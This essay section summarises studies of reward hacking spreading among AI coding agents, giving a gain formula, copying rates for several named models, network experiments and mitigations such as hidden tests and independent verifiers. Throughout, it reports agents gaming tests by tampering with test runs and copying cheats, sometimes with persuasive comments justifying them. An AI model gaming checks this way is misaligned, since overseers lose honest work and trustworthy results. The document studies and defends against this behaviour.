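AI agents often work from one another's code, so an error can pass between models without changing their weights. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) estimated a gain for this process in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They used reinforcement learning to produce agents that pass coding tests by tampering with the test run, for example by ending it before a failure registers. Other agents then saw k submissions that had passed the tests, wrote their own code, and handed their passing submissions to the next agent.

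When cheats make up a small fraction x of passing submissions, an agent sees one with a probability of about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent copies a cheat when exactly one of its k examples contains it, and u the chance that it passes when none does. The next fraction is then about x × kθ/u, so

gain = kθ/u.

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the gain is 0.6 on easy tasks, where agents pass 80% of the time, and 1.7 on hard tasks, where they pass 30% of the time. The gain is higher on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

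The experiments followed this pattern. Across all tasks, genuine solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the agent that first cheated had left, and it grew in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. Code comments justifying the cheat became more common and more persuasive along those chains, and the estimated gain exceeded 1 when the examples contained such comments. Given five examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 74% of submissions, while GPT-5.5 copied it in 0.2%.

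*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was told to solve a programming problem without tailoring its code to the tests, one of which was faulty and failed every correct solution. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of the agents using this model cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

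Such copying removes the independence that makes several agents safer than one. If four agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all four would cheat on the same problem about once in 42,000 attempts. If the first cheats 7% of the time and the other three each copy it at the 94% rate, all four cheat about once in 17 attempts. Agreement among the four would then be weak evidence that their solution is honest.

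To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid placed a single permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, growing about 40% per round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and other agents 2%. The planted agent had only six neighbours, so copying from it can't explain all of this. In a separate test, seeing six honest teammates fail also raised cheating, from zero to 14%. The result also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem, no agents in the networks cheated, and in smaller tests Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

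### What lowers the gain

Restarting a model removes errors in its weights or conversation, but not errors in the data it receives next. The restarts by Roe and colleagues stopped most amplification, but a trait could still persist for 20 cycles through the training examples alone. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so little of the habit passed through the notes. OpenAI removed the source of the error, a reward for creature words, and also filtered those words out of later training sets.

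Labels from outside the loop can be very effective if they cover errors the verifier misses. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues revealed whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were correct, and used those labels to push the policy away from wrong answers that had been accepted. Accuracy reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, by contrast, auditing 40% of all items lowered the error rate only from 25% to 22%. Many of the audited items were ones the verifier already judged well. The digit task also had one simple error, copying the hint, so each label carried over easily to other prompts.

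A checker that has neither trained on the chain's output nor read its history can't inherit the chain's errors. This may be why the essay judge stayed close to human scores when it didn't see the conversation. Such a checker can still start with its own blind spots. In a simulation, using four verifiers with independent blind spots lowered the error rate from 25% to 14%, but required four checks per answer.

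A check also has to keep rejected work away from later stages. If a verifier passes 30% of cheats and 90% of honest solutions, and agents see only what passes, the gain in Hu and colleagues' formula is divided by three, so a gain of 1.7 would fall to about 0.6. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents who saw it cheated.

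The timing of a warning also matters. When a teammate's cheat had no label, a warning from an honest agent held cheating to 20%. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before the code is accepted.
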